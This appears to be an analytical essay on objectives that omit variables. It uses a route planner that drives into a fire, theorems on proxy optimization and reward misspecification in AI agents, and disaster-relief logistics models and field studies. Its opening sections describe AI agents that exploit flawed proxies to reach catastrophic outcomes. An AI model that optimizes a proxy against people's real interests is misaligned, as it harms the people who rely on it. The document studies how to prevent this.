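*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing every attribute isn't always enough to escape these theorems. In its example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

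The theorem covers worlds in which the attributes have upper and lower limits. In some states of such a world, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would find even one of these states terrible, then some objective that includes every attribute leads to it when optimized. So a designer who finds the missing variable still has to decide how much it should count.

An objective can also be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In another of their examples, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction, and one of the four possible settings makes two trains collide. If the agent's objective agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the collision the top score, the agent picks the collision. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a wrong score for one of them could have the same effect.

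The error in the objective can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a very good one, which it can visit only occasionally. If the objective assigns even a modest reward to the intermediate state, an agent that maximizes average reward may stay there permanently, which is the worst thing it could do.

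These proofs show that bad objectives exist. Cross and colleagues point out that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one, and that the objective they constructed for one proof isn't particularly natural. But the commute example suggests that a fairly natural objective can have its error in exactly the wrong place, since fires do empty roads.

The railway agent can choose any setting, so one wrong score decides what it does every time. The route planner has no control over fires, so its wrong score matters on only one day in 1,000. If the planner could order evacuations, a 22-minute trip would be the best result available, and a strong enough optimizer would empty the back road every morning to get it.

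### An omitted attribute or an omitted fact

This difference limits how much we can learn about fires from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. We can fit the commute into their model by treating the driver's safety as an attribute that the objective leaves out. Theorem 1 would then lead us to expect the planner to reduce safety to its minimum. On 999 days the planner does not do this, because giving up safety would save no time. Safety can be traded for time only when there is a fire, and the model has no variable for such circumstances. Neth notes that the model contains no uncertainty.

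The distinction also matters for repair. When a system gradually uses up an unmentioned attribute, people may be able to notice the decline and change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a mentioned one. Without that assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

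Their method uses sensitivity, the value people gain per unit of resource spent on an attribute. At regular intervals, the designer writes a new proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities. As long as the machine doesn't move too far before the next revision, every gain in the proxy is also a gain for people.

In the ranking example, the starting sensitivities are 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to begin with the first pair. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. This is the best possible state, and a designer who checked the sensitivities at that point would know to stop.

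Another remedy is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but there may be no gains to make. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the system in the ranking example can't improve on its starting point.

Regularly revising the planner would do little to protect the commuter. Nothing declines for 999 days, so a designer who reviewed the planner every evening would have no reason to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also requires that the machine not change the world faster than people can react, but a car can reach a fire within minutes.

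### When a loss counts as catastrophic

None of these theorems separates a catastrophe from an ordinary bad result in a way that fits the usual worry about AI. Cross and colleagues call an outcome fully catastrophic only if it is the worst one possible. Marklund and colleagues think this is too strict, because a system that pursues the wrong goal would usually do less damage than an equally capable one that set out to cause harm. Their scale runs from the *baseline value*, which people can expect if nobody deploys the system, down to the *orthogonal value*, which people can expect from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. To make the orthogonal value precise, they use the simplest distribution of such events, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

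For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

performance ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, illustrates the orthogonal value. A very short program could fill every position in the world with a random block. The result would almost certainly contain none of the city a player had spent months building. It would also be very unlikely to contain a city the player would hate, which a malicious builder might produce. In a smaller example, an agent moves around a 48-by-48 grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

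All of these values are averages over everything the designer is uncertain about, so they can make a rare catastrophe look minor. Suppose that without the planner the commuter would always take the main road. The planner is then worse than the baseline if the harm from the fire is worth more than 33 minutes. Suppose also that a day at the orthogonal value is about as bad as a day in the fire. Averaged over 1,000 days, the planner has covered only about a thousandth of the distance between the two reference points, so its performance is roughly 0.001-catastrophic, even though it is roughly 1-catastrophic on the day of the fire. A designer applying this definition to a rare hazard should probably calculate it separately for the days on which the hazard occurs.

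### How much a safe objective has to contain

In March 2026 the same three researchers asked how much information a designer would need to put into an objective to make it safe. They assumed that the designer writes the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment, and never changes it. They also assumed that the agent is very capable and that the objective scores only outcomes. Their main theorem gives a minimum:

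information ≥ (1 / *a*) × *K*

The left side is the number of bits that the written objective reveals about people's true preferences. On the right, *a* concerns attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face; *a* is the largest of these chances. *K* measures the gap between the level of performance that the designer considers safe and the level that a capable agent would reach with an objective that carried no information about people's preferences. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities are the safe level and the uninformed level, with an adjustment for how much the latter varies.)

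The 1/*a* term is less obvious. Suppose the designer describes one safe outcome in complete detail, but the agent has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach it. The designer then needs a second safe outcome as a fallback, then a third, and on average would have to list about 1,000 to find one the agent can reach. Complete contracts are impractical for the same reason.

The numbers determine whether the total is prohibitive. If the safe level is 0.9, the uninformed level is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, then *K* is about 5.5 bits and the minimum is about 5.5 million bits. That is a modest requirement, less than a megabyte. The researchers get a far larger requirement for a coding agent because they count everything the agent will ever observe as a single outcome. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

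The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real objectives don't work like this, because a single term for fire covers every burning road. The paper recognizes the problem and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. It argues that the number of fallbacks might still be enormous. But this version still assumes the groups are independent of each other, which seems too pessimistic, since someone who learns that drivers must avoid fires can guess that they should also avoid floods.

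Another assumption is that people's preferences don't depend on what the agent can achieve. This may be reasonable for a new kind of agent, but people tend to want things they have seen are possible.

Under these conditions, competent behavior is dangerous, while simple or even random behavior is safe. The same is true of the commute, where following the crude rule never leads into the fire.

### Limited optimization

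If an agent's competence is the problem, a designer can limit it. The March paper includes a result called Goldilocks' Law, which concerns an agent that is rewarded for its proxy score but penalized for departing from the policies that look best without any information about people's preferences. If some of those policies are actually better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is some objective and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than those policies do on average. So a limited agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useful. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

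A small change to the commute shows what such a limit might look like. Suppose roadworks slow the main road to 45 minutes on 100 of the ordinary days. The planner now takes the back road on those days and saves 5 minutes each time, or 500 minutes in total, plus the 33 minutes on the fire day. If the designer lets it leave the main road only for savings of ten minutes or less, it keeps the 500 minutes and avoids the fire without any information about fires. But this works only because the back road saves more than ten minutes on the fire day. If the back road saved only eight minutes during a fire, the limit would allow it. The limit would also rule out a safe 20-minute saving after a crash on the main road.

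Engineers already limit real systems in this way by stopping training early or penalizing them for straying from earlier behavior, so theorems about endless optimization overstate the danger from many of these systems. Neth also notes that Theorem 1 doesn't show how soon the harm occurs. But a route planner can do harm without much power, because it can optimize perfectly just by comparing two travel times and picking the smaller.

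Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for straying from a base policy in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the base policy scored −2,280 on the true objective, and optimizing average speed without a penalty lowered the score to −57,380. With the best penalty, the score was −1,150, not far from the −930 that the cars reached when trained on the true objective.

Another simulation is closer to the case of an omitted variable. A policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. On the true objective, the base policy scored −12.26, and optimizing the proxy without restriction lowered the score to −29.57. Optimizing with the best penalty brought it to −10.24, while training on the true objective brought it to −2.65. The penalty prevented the harm, but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over the base policy that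 came from training on the true objective. The best penalty was also chosen using true scores, which a designer unaware of the omission could not calculate.

Their theory does suggest how strong the penalty should be. It proves that

gain in true value ≥ (1 / *r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

where both gains are in standard deviations, *r* is the correlation under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. In the original commute, with the main road as the base policy, *r* is 1 and the formula calls for no penalty at all. The theorem still doesn't approve the trip into the fire, because it applies only to policies that never do anything the base policy never does. A designer who calculated the penalty from past trips and overlooked that condition would have no protection.

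### Using this to look for missing variables

A designer who wants to find omissions could start with the hazards that improve the score. For a route planner that minimizes travel time, the designer could ask an expert what terrible event could make a road look fast. The answers might include an evacuation, a police cordon or a collapsed bridge farther along. This question is more useful than asking for everything that can go wrong on a road, because many of those hazards, such as ice or a stalled truck, slow traffic down, so the planner already tends to avoid them. Similarly, the designer of a hospital scheduler that minimizes length of stay could ask what bad event shortens a stay, and would quickly think of patients who die or go home too early.

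Omitted attributes call for a different question: what could the system use up to raise its score? For the ranking system, the answer would be diversity and well-being. An expert asked only that question might never mention an evacuation, because the planner doesn't use up anything on an ordinary day.

It also helps to ask which variable makes an outcome bad. If an expert rejects a route because it passes a burning house and the designer only adds a rule against that street, the designer still has to list bad outcomes one at a time. A variable for fire covers every street, including those nobody discussed.

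Finally, a designer can check which cases give a planner its advantage over a simple rule. In the original commute, the whole advantage comes from one trip in 1,000, and a person who looked at that trip would probably ask why the back road was so empty. In the version with roadworks, the fire day accounts for only 33 of the 533 minutes saved, but it is still the largest saving on any single day. This check needs a record or simulation that includes the fire. On the other 999 days of the original commute, the planner does no better than the rule, so a record of only those days would contain no unusual trip to examine.

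## How emergency logistics models handle uncertain roads and demand

The commuter's route planner sends the car into a fire because its model doesn't include fires. Relief agencies already plan for disasters, and operations researchers, who build mathematical models of practical decisions, have long included floods, closed roads and sudden demand in the models they write for these agencies. Their work shows how much a designer can achieve by modeling uncertainty directly.

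Before a disaster, planners choose where to store relief goods and how much. Afterward, they choose which places to serve and which vehicles and roads to use. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, an encyclopedia of the field, list the main unknowns: how many people will need help, what they will need, and whether roads and other resources will be usable. Warnier, Alkema and Comes (2020) point out in *Humanitarian access, interrupted* that maps made before a disaster don't show the damage, so they are little help in judging which roads are usable.

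### One town and two warehouses

Suppose a town will need 10 truckloads of water after a storm. An agency can store water in a valley warehouse, 2 hours from the town across a low bridge, or in a ridge warehouse, 5 hours away by a mountain road. It adds up each plan's penalties in truck-hours: 2 for each load stored, the driving time for each load delivered, and 50 for each load the town needs but doesn't get.

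Let *x* and *y* be the loads stored in the valley and on the ridge, *a* and *b* the loads delivered from each, and *u* the shortfall. A fixed model treats all the conditions as certain:

minimize 2(*x* + *y*) + 2*a* + 5*b* + 50*u*

subject to *a* ≤ *x*, *b* ≤ *y* and *a* + *b* + *u* = 10

The best plan is to store all 10 loads in the valley, at a total cost of 40, but the town gets nothing if a flood closes the bridge.

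*Two-stage stochastic programming* splits the decision in two. The agency stores the water now, but it chooses the deliveries after the storm, when it can see whether the bridge is open. Each possible situation is a scenario *s* with a probability *p*(*s*), and *Q*(*x*, *y*, *s*) is the lowest possible cost of deliveries and shortfall in that scenario, given what the warehouses contain. The model is then

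minimize 2(*x* + *y*) + sum of *p*(*s*) × *Q*(*x*, *y*, *s*) over all scenarios

If the bridge has a 10% chance of closing, the best plan is to store 10 loads of water in each warehouse, for a total of twice what the town needs. Storage costs 40. Deliveries cost 20 if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, so the average total cost is 63, compared with 88 for the fixed plan. The agency pays for the extra water so that it can choose between the warehouses once it knows whether the bridge is open.

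*Robust optimization* doesn't need probabilities. The planner writes down a set *U* of conditions that might occur and picks the plan with the least bad worst case:

minimize, over *x* and *y*, the largest value of 2(*x* + *y*) + *Q*(*x*, *y*, *s*) for any *s* in *U*

Suppose *U* allows the bridge to be open or closed and the town to need anywhere from 8 to 12 loads. The worst case is a closed bridge and a need for 12 loads. The robust plan stores 12 loads on the ridge and none in the valley, because water stored in the valley can't reach the town when the bridge is closed. The plan's cost never exceeds 84, but it is slow on an ordinary day.

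The last approach is a *chance constraint*, a condition that has to hold with at least a stated probability:

probability that (loads able to get through ≥ loads needed) is at least 1 − ε

Here the planner minimizes the cost on an ordinary day, when the bridge is open and the town needs 10 loads, while meeting the agency's reliability requirement. Storing everything in the valley is enough for 90% reliability, but for 95% the agency also has to keep 10 loads on the ridge.

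| Model | Valley loads | Ridge loads | Cost on an ordinary day | Loads delivered if the bridge closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Two-stage | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Robust | 0 | 12 | 74 | 10 |
| Chance constraint, 90% | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Chance constraint, 95% | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

A chance constraint limits how often a plan fails but not how badly. If a plan must meet demand with 90% probability, it can leave the town a single load short or without any water in the other 10% of cases. The planner can also ignore any single hazard rarer than ε, so a chance constraint alone is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

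### Typhoon Noru

In *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) applied both approaches to Typhoon Noru, which struck the Philippines in September 2022. They first asked when an agency should ship water from the United States, which takes 24 hours. Earlier models mostly fixed the time of shipment in advance. Waiting gives planners a better forecast. Between 49 hours and 1 hour before landfall, the predicted landfall location moved about 70 miles, and the range of likely locations narrowed from roughly 220 miles to 110.

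Their method chooses storage sites for the most likely storm track, with a penalty for sites that the storm might destroy. It then keeps the stocks where they are and recalculates the deliveries for five possible landfall zones. Weighting the results by probability gives the expected hours needed to finish all deliveries and the expected percentage of unmet demand for each shipping time. This is simpler than a true two-stage program, because the main optimization doesn't include decisions that adapt to each outcome.

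| Shipped, hours before landfall | Expected delivery time plus lateness (hours) | Unmet demand (%) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | 106 | 29 | 135 |
| 37 | 98 | 28 | 127 |
| 25 | 75 | 20 | 96 |
| 13 | 82 | 15 | 97 |
| 1 | 89 | 9 | 98 |

The model adds hours to percentage points (with some rounding) and selects the shipping time with the lowest score, which is 25 hours before landfall. The later times score almost as well. If a planner counted each point of unmet demand as 1.5 hours instead of one, the best choice would be to ship the water one hour before landfall. The water would then be in transit when the typhoon struck, and the timing model has no variable for whether an airport or port could receive it. Kilb and colleagues recognize that the weights are a matter of judgment and recommend showing planners all the options where possible.

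This plan stored much of the water in Manila, which was outside the predicted track and close to the people who would need it. But many of them were north of the city, and trucks would depend heavily on a single expressway to reach them. The model had a variable for losing a warehouse but none for losing the road out of it, so the modelers wrote a second model for the roads.

The second model pits two programs, Blue and Red, against each other. Blue plans the quickest deliveries on intact roads. Red finds the road segments that carry the most trucks and adds a penalty for using them, as if they had been damaged. Blue then plans again with the penalties included. After three rounds, truck trips in the central corridor had fallen from 109 to 38, and the load on the busiest segment from 31 to 22. Traffic rose from 1 to 25 trucks on a western route and from 18 to 61 on an eastern one.

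The new plan started more slowly, but both plans finished about 90% of deliveries within roughly 350 to 400 minutes. Modelers call the performance given up for such protection the price of robustness, and here it was small because the area had other usable roads. In the town with two warehouses, the price of robustness was 34 truck-hours on an ordinary day. The tutorial reports how widely the trucks spread out, but not how much aid would arrive after a road failed, so its evidence of protection is indirect.

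Kilb and colleagues recommend probabilistic models when planners trust the probabilities and can accept some variation in results. They prefer robust models when the worst outcomes are catastrophic or nobody can estimate the odds, as with damage to individual roads. Averages are most useful when good and bad results have many chances to balance out, but an agency may face only a few large disasters. A navigation company with millions of trips has less reason to distrust averages, though a good average can still include trips that take drivers into a fire.

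### Finding a blocked road on arrival

An agency often has to send trucks before anyone has checked the roads. In *Online optimization of first-responder routes in disaster response logistics*, responders find out that a road is blocked only when they reach one end of it. "Online" here means deciding as information comes in. The basic version of this problem, with one driver and one destination, is called the Canadian traveller problem, after drivers who find roads closed by snow.

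A simple strategy comes with a guarantee. The driver takes the shortest route that might still be open. On meeting a blocked road, the driver goes back to the start and tries the next shortest. If *k* roads are blocked and the shortest route that is really open has length *L*, then

distance driven ≤ (2*k* + 1) × *L*

Each failed attempt follows a route no longer than *L*, because the driver always picks the shortest candidate and the open route was one of the candidates. The driver therefore travels at most 2*L* going out and back. Each failure also reveals a new blocked road, so there can be at most *k* failures. The successful trip adds at most *L*.

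No strategy without random choices can guarantee a smaller multiple. Suppose *k* + 1 separate roads of length *L* lead to the town, and any blockage is at the far end. Whatever order the driver chooses, the first *k* roads may all be blocked. Trying the roads in random order reduces the average distance to (*k* + 1) × *L*, because the driver meets only half of the blockages on average.

The guarantee is fairly weak for relief work. With two blocked roads, a delivery that should take 5 hours could take 25. The guarantee also holds only if a truck can turn around and the road behind it stays open, which is doubtful in a rising flood.

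More importantly for hidden constraints, the problem assumes that travellers know what counts as a blocked road and will recognize one on reaching it, even if they don't know in advance which roads are blocked. Philip Paxson had no barrier to warn him when he reached the collapsed bridge in Hickory at night. A bridge that is too weak for a loaded truck can also look usable.

### Constraints that no scenario contains

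Suppose the road from the ridge warehouse crosses a small bridge that can't hold a loaded truck, and nobody at the agency knows this. On an ordinary day, the fixed plan still delivers all 10 loads because it never uses that road. The two-stage plan also delivers all 10, but nobody realizes that its backup is unusable. The robust plan delivers none because it sends every load over that bridge.

So the plan with the most flood protection is the only one that fails in good weather. To avoid the flood risk, the planner relied entirely on a road whose hazards they did not know. The plan's cost still stays at or below 84 for every condition in *U*, but *U* does not include a weak bridge. The two-stage model and the chance constraint have the same limitation, because they can assign probabilities only to scenarios that someone has written down.

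The typhoon model limits the weight each truck can carry but not the weight on each bridge. A planner who knew a bridge was weak could remove heavy trucks from the list of vehicles allowed on that route. If the planner doesn't know, spreading trucks over smaller roads may increase the chance that one will cross a weak bridge.

Red's method offers some protection against causes that nobody has named. It penalizes busy roads without specifying what might close them, so the new plan helps whether the cause is a landslide or a police checkpoint. McCarthy's general category of "something wrong with the boat" works similarly. The planner only has to anticipate the effect, which here is the loss of a busy road. But a checkpoint at the edge of town could stop trucks from every direction, in which case spreading them over several roads would not help.

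An evacuation order can make the model's measure of success wrong. If the residents have left, delivering 10 loads to the town on time still counts as a perfect result, with *u* equal to zero, even though the people who need the water may be in a shelter elsewhere. Adding more flood scenarios would not reveal the error, because they would all still place the demand in the town.

Models that vary only roads and demand can miss failures in the responders' own equipment. *Staging of Resources* reports that during the 2003 blackout around the Great Lakes, the American Automobile Association in and near Cleveland lost the use of half its 400 emergency trucks because their onboard computers couldn't receive routing data. A planner whose scenarios covered only damaged roads and stranded drivers would have counted all 400 trucks as available.

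Emergencies can also relax constraints. A workshop summary from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics (MIT CTL, 2025) describes emergency calls about fuel supplies, in which participants discuss road conditions and requests to waive rules such as weight limits. A model that contains only the ordinary legal limit could reject a load that is temporarily allowed. But a waiver doesn't strengthen a bridge, so the model needs separate variables for the legal and physical limits. Modelers could find several such variables in the agenda of one of these calls.

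### Why relief agencies seldom use these models

Shefa, Milburn and Gralla (2026), in *Online path planning for disaster response*, compared models for routing trucks on damaged roads with what American relief organizations do. They used the research literature to write an interview guide and interviewed logistics practitioners from federal, state, nonprofit and private organizations. They then sorted the answers by topic and compared them with the models' assumptions. According to their conference abstract of the work, *A Qualitative Study to Explore Gaps Between Theory and Practice*, the topics included who plans the route, what the planner is trying to achieve, and how people find out and share which roads are open.

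They found four important mismatches between the models and current practice, which probably could not support models that run inside drivers' vehicles, need the probability that each road is open, assume immediate updates on road conditions, or sacrifice reliability for speed. Three of these mismatches concern equipment or information, so better technology and data sharing might fix them. The need for probabilities is a particular problem for two-stage models and chance constraints.

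The fourth mismatch is in the objective. Researchers assume that truckers want the fastest route into a disaster area, but Gralla said in GW Engineering's *Understanding How Disaster Response Planning Differs in Theory and Practice* (2025) that they more often want the most reliable one. Interviews revealed this preference, which more accurate travel times would not have shown.

Choosing reliable roads may also protect against constraints that nobody has listed. If a dispatcher prefers a road because loaded trucks got through on it yesterday, those trucks have already tested its bridges, even if the dispatcher doesn't know that one bridge has a weight limit. This protection is limited because conditions can change overnight and the next truck may be heavier.

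In *Do Optimization Models for Humanitarian Operations Need a Paradigm Shift?*, De Vries and Van Wassenhove argue that a more basic reason agencies seldom adopt advanced planning models is that the benefits often don't justify the cost. They drew on more than a decade of work with humanitarian organizations, interviews with eight logistics experts and three consultants, and a modeling study. In their interviews and literature review, they found no evidence that any humanitarian organization had implemented advanced planning and routing methods.

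One explanation is that there is often little to optimize, since a relief vehicle may have only one destination and few roads to choose from. An advanced system also needs software, training and data, and field staff may not trust a program's instructions if they can't see how it produced them.

The modeling study compared two ways of planning, using data from one organization's typical program. In the advanced system, a central office considered travel times and the urgency of each request, while in the basic system, local staff considered only travel times. The advanced system did worse in every context shown, increasing the harm from late aid by 6.8% to 23.4%. The central office lacked local information, such as weather, security and road conditions, and this outweighed the benefit of considering urgency.

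This result suggests that modelers can also handle an unnamed constraint by leaving the decision to someone who knows about it. A local driver can avoid a weak bridge without telling a modeler that it exists. But a driver from elsewhere may not know the bridge is weak, and local staff can't see which of two distant towns needs water more urgently. When uncertainty is high and urgency varies widely, De Vries and Van Wassenhove recommend a hybrid, in which a central office might set priorities while local staff choose the routes.

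Their comparison also comes from a model, a kind of evidence they consider comparatively weak. The result would be more convincing if agencies had tried both systems in the field. Its direction still makes sense, because a central planner can only optimize with the information that reaches it.

*Reconciling Rigor vs. Relevance* makes a similar complaint about humanitarian fleet management, where organizations did not implement the research they paid for. It proposes making the organizational context of a decision explicit before optimizing. That seems sensible, especially since relief planners often formulate a problem while solving it.

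### The case for simple models

Modelers can reasonably answer these criticisms by pointing out that a model doesn't have to include everything to improve on what people do now. Gralla herself told GW Engineering that real problems are messy and that researchers have to simplify them to make progress.

She has also worked with FEMA, the U.S. federal disaster agency, which has to decide where to put recovery centers for survivors after a disaster and how to staff them. She and two colleagues built two models for these decisions and compared them with actual operations on cost and service, according to the Decision Sciences Institute's *Study looks at ways FEMA can improve data-based decisions*. In *Optimizing service center siting for disaster response*, Moline, Goentzel and Gralla (2023) report significant opportunities to save money and conclude that even simple decision tools can bring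 major benefits. They add that an easy-to-use model can build support for more sophisticated ones.

This reply is strongest when people have time to check a plan before acting on it. If an official sees that a proposed recovery center has no parking, they can choose another building, and the model has still saved work. The reply is weaker when a truck follows a computed route at night, because the driver may be the first person to notice a missing constraint, and by then the truck may already be on a bridge.

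### Building a model from field evidence

In *A methodology for developing evidence-based optimization models in humanitarian logistics*, Baharmand, Vega and colleagues (2022) tried to find the missing constraints before writing the model. They demonstrated their method on the response to the 2015 Nepal earthquakes, which killed nearly 9,000 people. The problem was where to put temporary distribution centers and what resources to give them.

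A research team reviewed existing models and found assumptions that no relief agency could rely on, such as unlimited space in trucks and warehouses. About eight weeks after the first earthquake in Nepal, the team went there to see how responders made logistics decisions. They conducted 31 interviews, 16 of them with logisticians who had at least ten years' experience, and collected maps, reports and observations. They compared their findings with reports from the 2010 Haiti earthquake and two typhoons in the Philippines before building their models.

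The fieldwork changed the models. Practitioners considered only sites that they could still reach by main roads and that had access to a helipad. A modeler working from a road map might never think of the helipad. Responders focused on speed and cost in the first phase, then also considered the share of demand they could meet once they had better information about needs. The researchers therefore wrote one model for each phase.

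Testing the models with practitioners took about two years. The researchers compared the models' calculations with the practitioners' own figures and looked for the reason whenever a cost or time differed. They found costs and delays that the models had left out, and added them. An unexplained difference can reveal a missing variable even if nobody mentions it in an interview. The comparison works best for routine omissions, though, because a constraint that matters only in a rare emergency may not affect the figures from one earthquake.

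Interviews have limits too. Some people knew only about their own responsibilities, so the researchers had to talk to many people in the same organization. An agency looking for constraints on a truck route would similarly need to ask drivers and road engineers as well as the head of logistics.

Several practitioners also said in the interviews that distribution should be fair, but some meant giving priority to certain regions or groups, while others meant delivering on time. The researchers could not define fairness clearly enough to put it in a formula, so they left it for future work. Their models could therefore serve a remote village last whenever that saved time and money, even if every planner they had interviewed would have objected.

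## Generating alternative plans to bring out unstated constraints

The relief workers whom Baharmand and colleagues interviewed could not agree on a definition of fairness, but many of them could probably have recognized an unfair plan. *Modeling to generate alternatives* uses this ability. A computer produces several very different plans that all score well, and a modeler shows them to people who know the situation and asks what is wrong with each.

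*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) proposed the method for public planning, where mathematical models leave out some important issues. These issues may be qualitative, unknown, or "unrevealed by decisionmakers". Many planning models have a large number of solutions with nearly the same score but drastically different decisions, and some may be much better on the issues the model leaves out. The paper applied the method to a regional planning commission's land-use model and produced plans that performed well on the modeled objectives but laid out the land very differently.

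The method seems best suited to unrevealed issues, where someone knows about a constraint but hasn't mentioned it. If nobody knows about the constraint, whoever reviews the plan has to work it out on the spot.

### Hop-skip-jump

The paper's algorithm is called hop-skip-jump. Suppose an agency has to send a convoy from a port to an inland camp, and its model minimizes the trucks' total driving time. There are five possible plans:

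| Plan | Roads used | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Coast road, bridge, market road | 100 |
| B | Coast road, bridge, school road | 101 |
| C | Coast road, ridge road | 106 |
| D | Quarry road, forest road | 109 |
| E | Quarry road, lake road | 125 |

The modeler then takes these steps:

1. Solve the model for the best plan, which is A.
2. Choose a margin. With a margin of 10%, any plan of up to 110 hours counts as near-optimal, which rules out E.
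3. Find the near-optimal plan that makes the least use of roads already chosen.
4. Repeat, counting the roads in every earlier plan, until a plan comes up again.
5. Show the plans to people who know the ground.

In steps 3 and 4, the computer solves

minimize the sum of *n*(*k*) × *x*(*k*) over all roads *k*

subject to total hours ≤ 1.1 × 100

where *x*(*k*) is 1 if the new plan uses road *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *n*(*k*) is the number of earlier plans that used it.

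In the first round, plan B scores 2 because it shares two roads with A. Plan C scores 1 and D scores 0, so the computer picks D. In the second round, the roads in D count as well, which raises D's score to 2, and the computer picks C. In the third round, D has the lowest score again, so the search stops. Crozier (2025) points out in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* that without the running count, the computer would probably return to the original plan.

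The search never produces plan B, even though it is the second-best plan. If the modeler had instead asked for the three best plans, two of them would have crossed the same bridge.

A local planner looks at A, C and D and rejects A, because the bridge can't carry loaded trucks. She may never have mentioned this because she drives across the bridge every day in a car and nobody asked her about trucks. Adding a weight limit for every bridge is better than just deleting this one from the model, since others may be weak too. If the ridge road has no weak bridges, the best plan is now C, and the new rule has added 6 hours.

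She could have rejected plan A even if it had been the only one she saw, but the alternatives give her something to compare it with and a replacement once she rejects it. They also let her object to roads that the best plan doesn't use. For example, she might say that there are landmines along the forest road. Today's convoy won't take that road, but the model might choose it if a landslide closes the ridge. Stochastic and robust relief models rely heavily on backup routes, so someone should check those too.

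### When every plan uses the bridge

Now suppose that plans C and D don't exist, and the only way to avoid the bridge is to drive around the lake, which takes 125 hours. With a 10% margin, hop-skip-jump returns A and B, which differ only in the last stretch of road. The planner compares the market road with the school road and may well object to trucks passing a school. Both plans use the bridge, so comparing them doesn't draw her attention to it.

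A modeler can check for this by minimizing the number of trucks on the bridge while keeping the total within 110 hours. If every truck still crosses the bridge, then all near-optimal plans depend on it. Energy modelers use this approach, which they call variable min/max, to find the smallest and largest possible use of each technology. The modeler can then ask the planner about the bridge directly, or find the best plan that avoids it, with no limit on total hours, and show the planner the 125-hour plan next to the 100-hour one.

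The margin causes more trouble when a hazard improves the score. In the invented commute, the back road takes 22 minutes on the day of the fire, so a 10% margin allows trips of up to about 24 minutes, and the only near-optimal plan is to drive into the fire. Including the 55-minute main road would take a margin of 150%. On an ordinary day, the back road takes a third longer than the main road, so a 10% margin excludes it and nobody gets a chance to say what happens there in a fire.

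Even if the back road did appear, a reviewer would probably judge it by ordinary conditions. The convoy's bridge is too weak every day, so anyone who knows this can object to using it. The reviewer would object to the back road only if they imagined a fire or someone proposed one as a scenario.

### Newer algorithms

Hop-skip-jump can also miss many plans within the margin. In *ORACLE*, Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) compared several methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. They explored how much capacity to build for each of six kinds of power plant, and gave each method up to 200 rounds. After each round, they measured how far an undiscovered near-optimal plan could still be from the plans already found.

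Hop-skip-jump barely changed this distance. Three other methods, including variable min/max and one that searches in random directions, reduced it from 40 gigawatts to about 4.5. Turan and colleagues' method, ORACLE, reduced it to 1 gigawatt in 30 rounds and 0.1 in 144. Hop-skip-jump found nothing close to a near-optimal plan that combined a lot of wind, solar and gas power. Someone who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that building a lot of wind power meant giving up the other two.

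ORACLE works by closing in on the near-optimal plans from both sides. In this kind of model, any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so the known plans and their mixtures form an inner region. The algorithm also keeps an outer region that is certain to contain every near-optimal plan. In each round, it

1. finds the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner region;
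2. uses the energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point;
3. adds this plan to the inner region and, if the point itself was not near-optimal, cuts it out of the outer region.

It stops when the two regions are close enough together.

The first of these steps becomes very slow as the number of known plans grows. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) report that it took more than eight hours by round 94 on a model of Europe's electricity system. They prove that at least one of the farthest points is always a corner of the outer region, so the computer only has to check the corners. With this change, the step never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

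Both algorithms guarantee coverage only of the quantities that the modeler chose to explore. Two plans with the same six capacities count as the same plan in the Swiss study, even if only one puts wind turbines next to a village. A relief modeler who explored only how many loads to send from each warehouse could map every near-optimal combination without showing the planner a plan that uses a different bridge. The guarantee also relies on mixing plans, which works for amounts such as gigawatts but not generally for yes-or-no decisions.

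Crozier used the method to choose which transmission lines in a power grid to switch on or off. The full equations for electricity flow are too hard to solve quickly for this purpose, so researchers often use a simplified model. Sometimes that model picks a set of lines that the real grid can't operate with. Crozier took 13 networks where this happened, generated alternatives with similar costs, and checked them against the full equations. In all 13, at least one alternative worked.

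This is good evidence that a plan that satisfies an omitted constraint can have nearly the same score as one that breaks it. But the engineers already knew the omitted constraints, and a computer could check them. In the convoy example, the local planner has to do the checking herself, and she can only check for things she knows or can work out.

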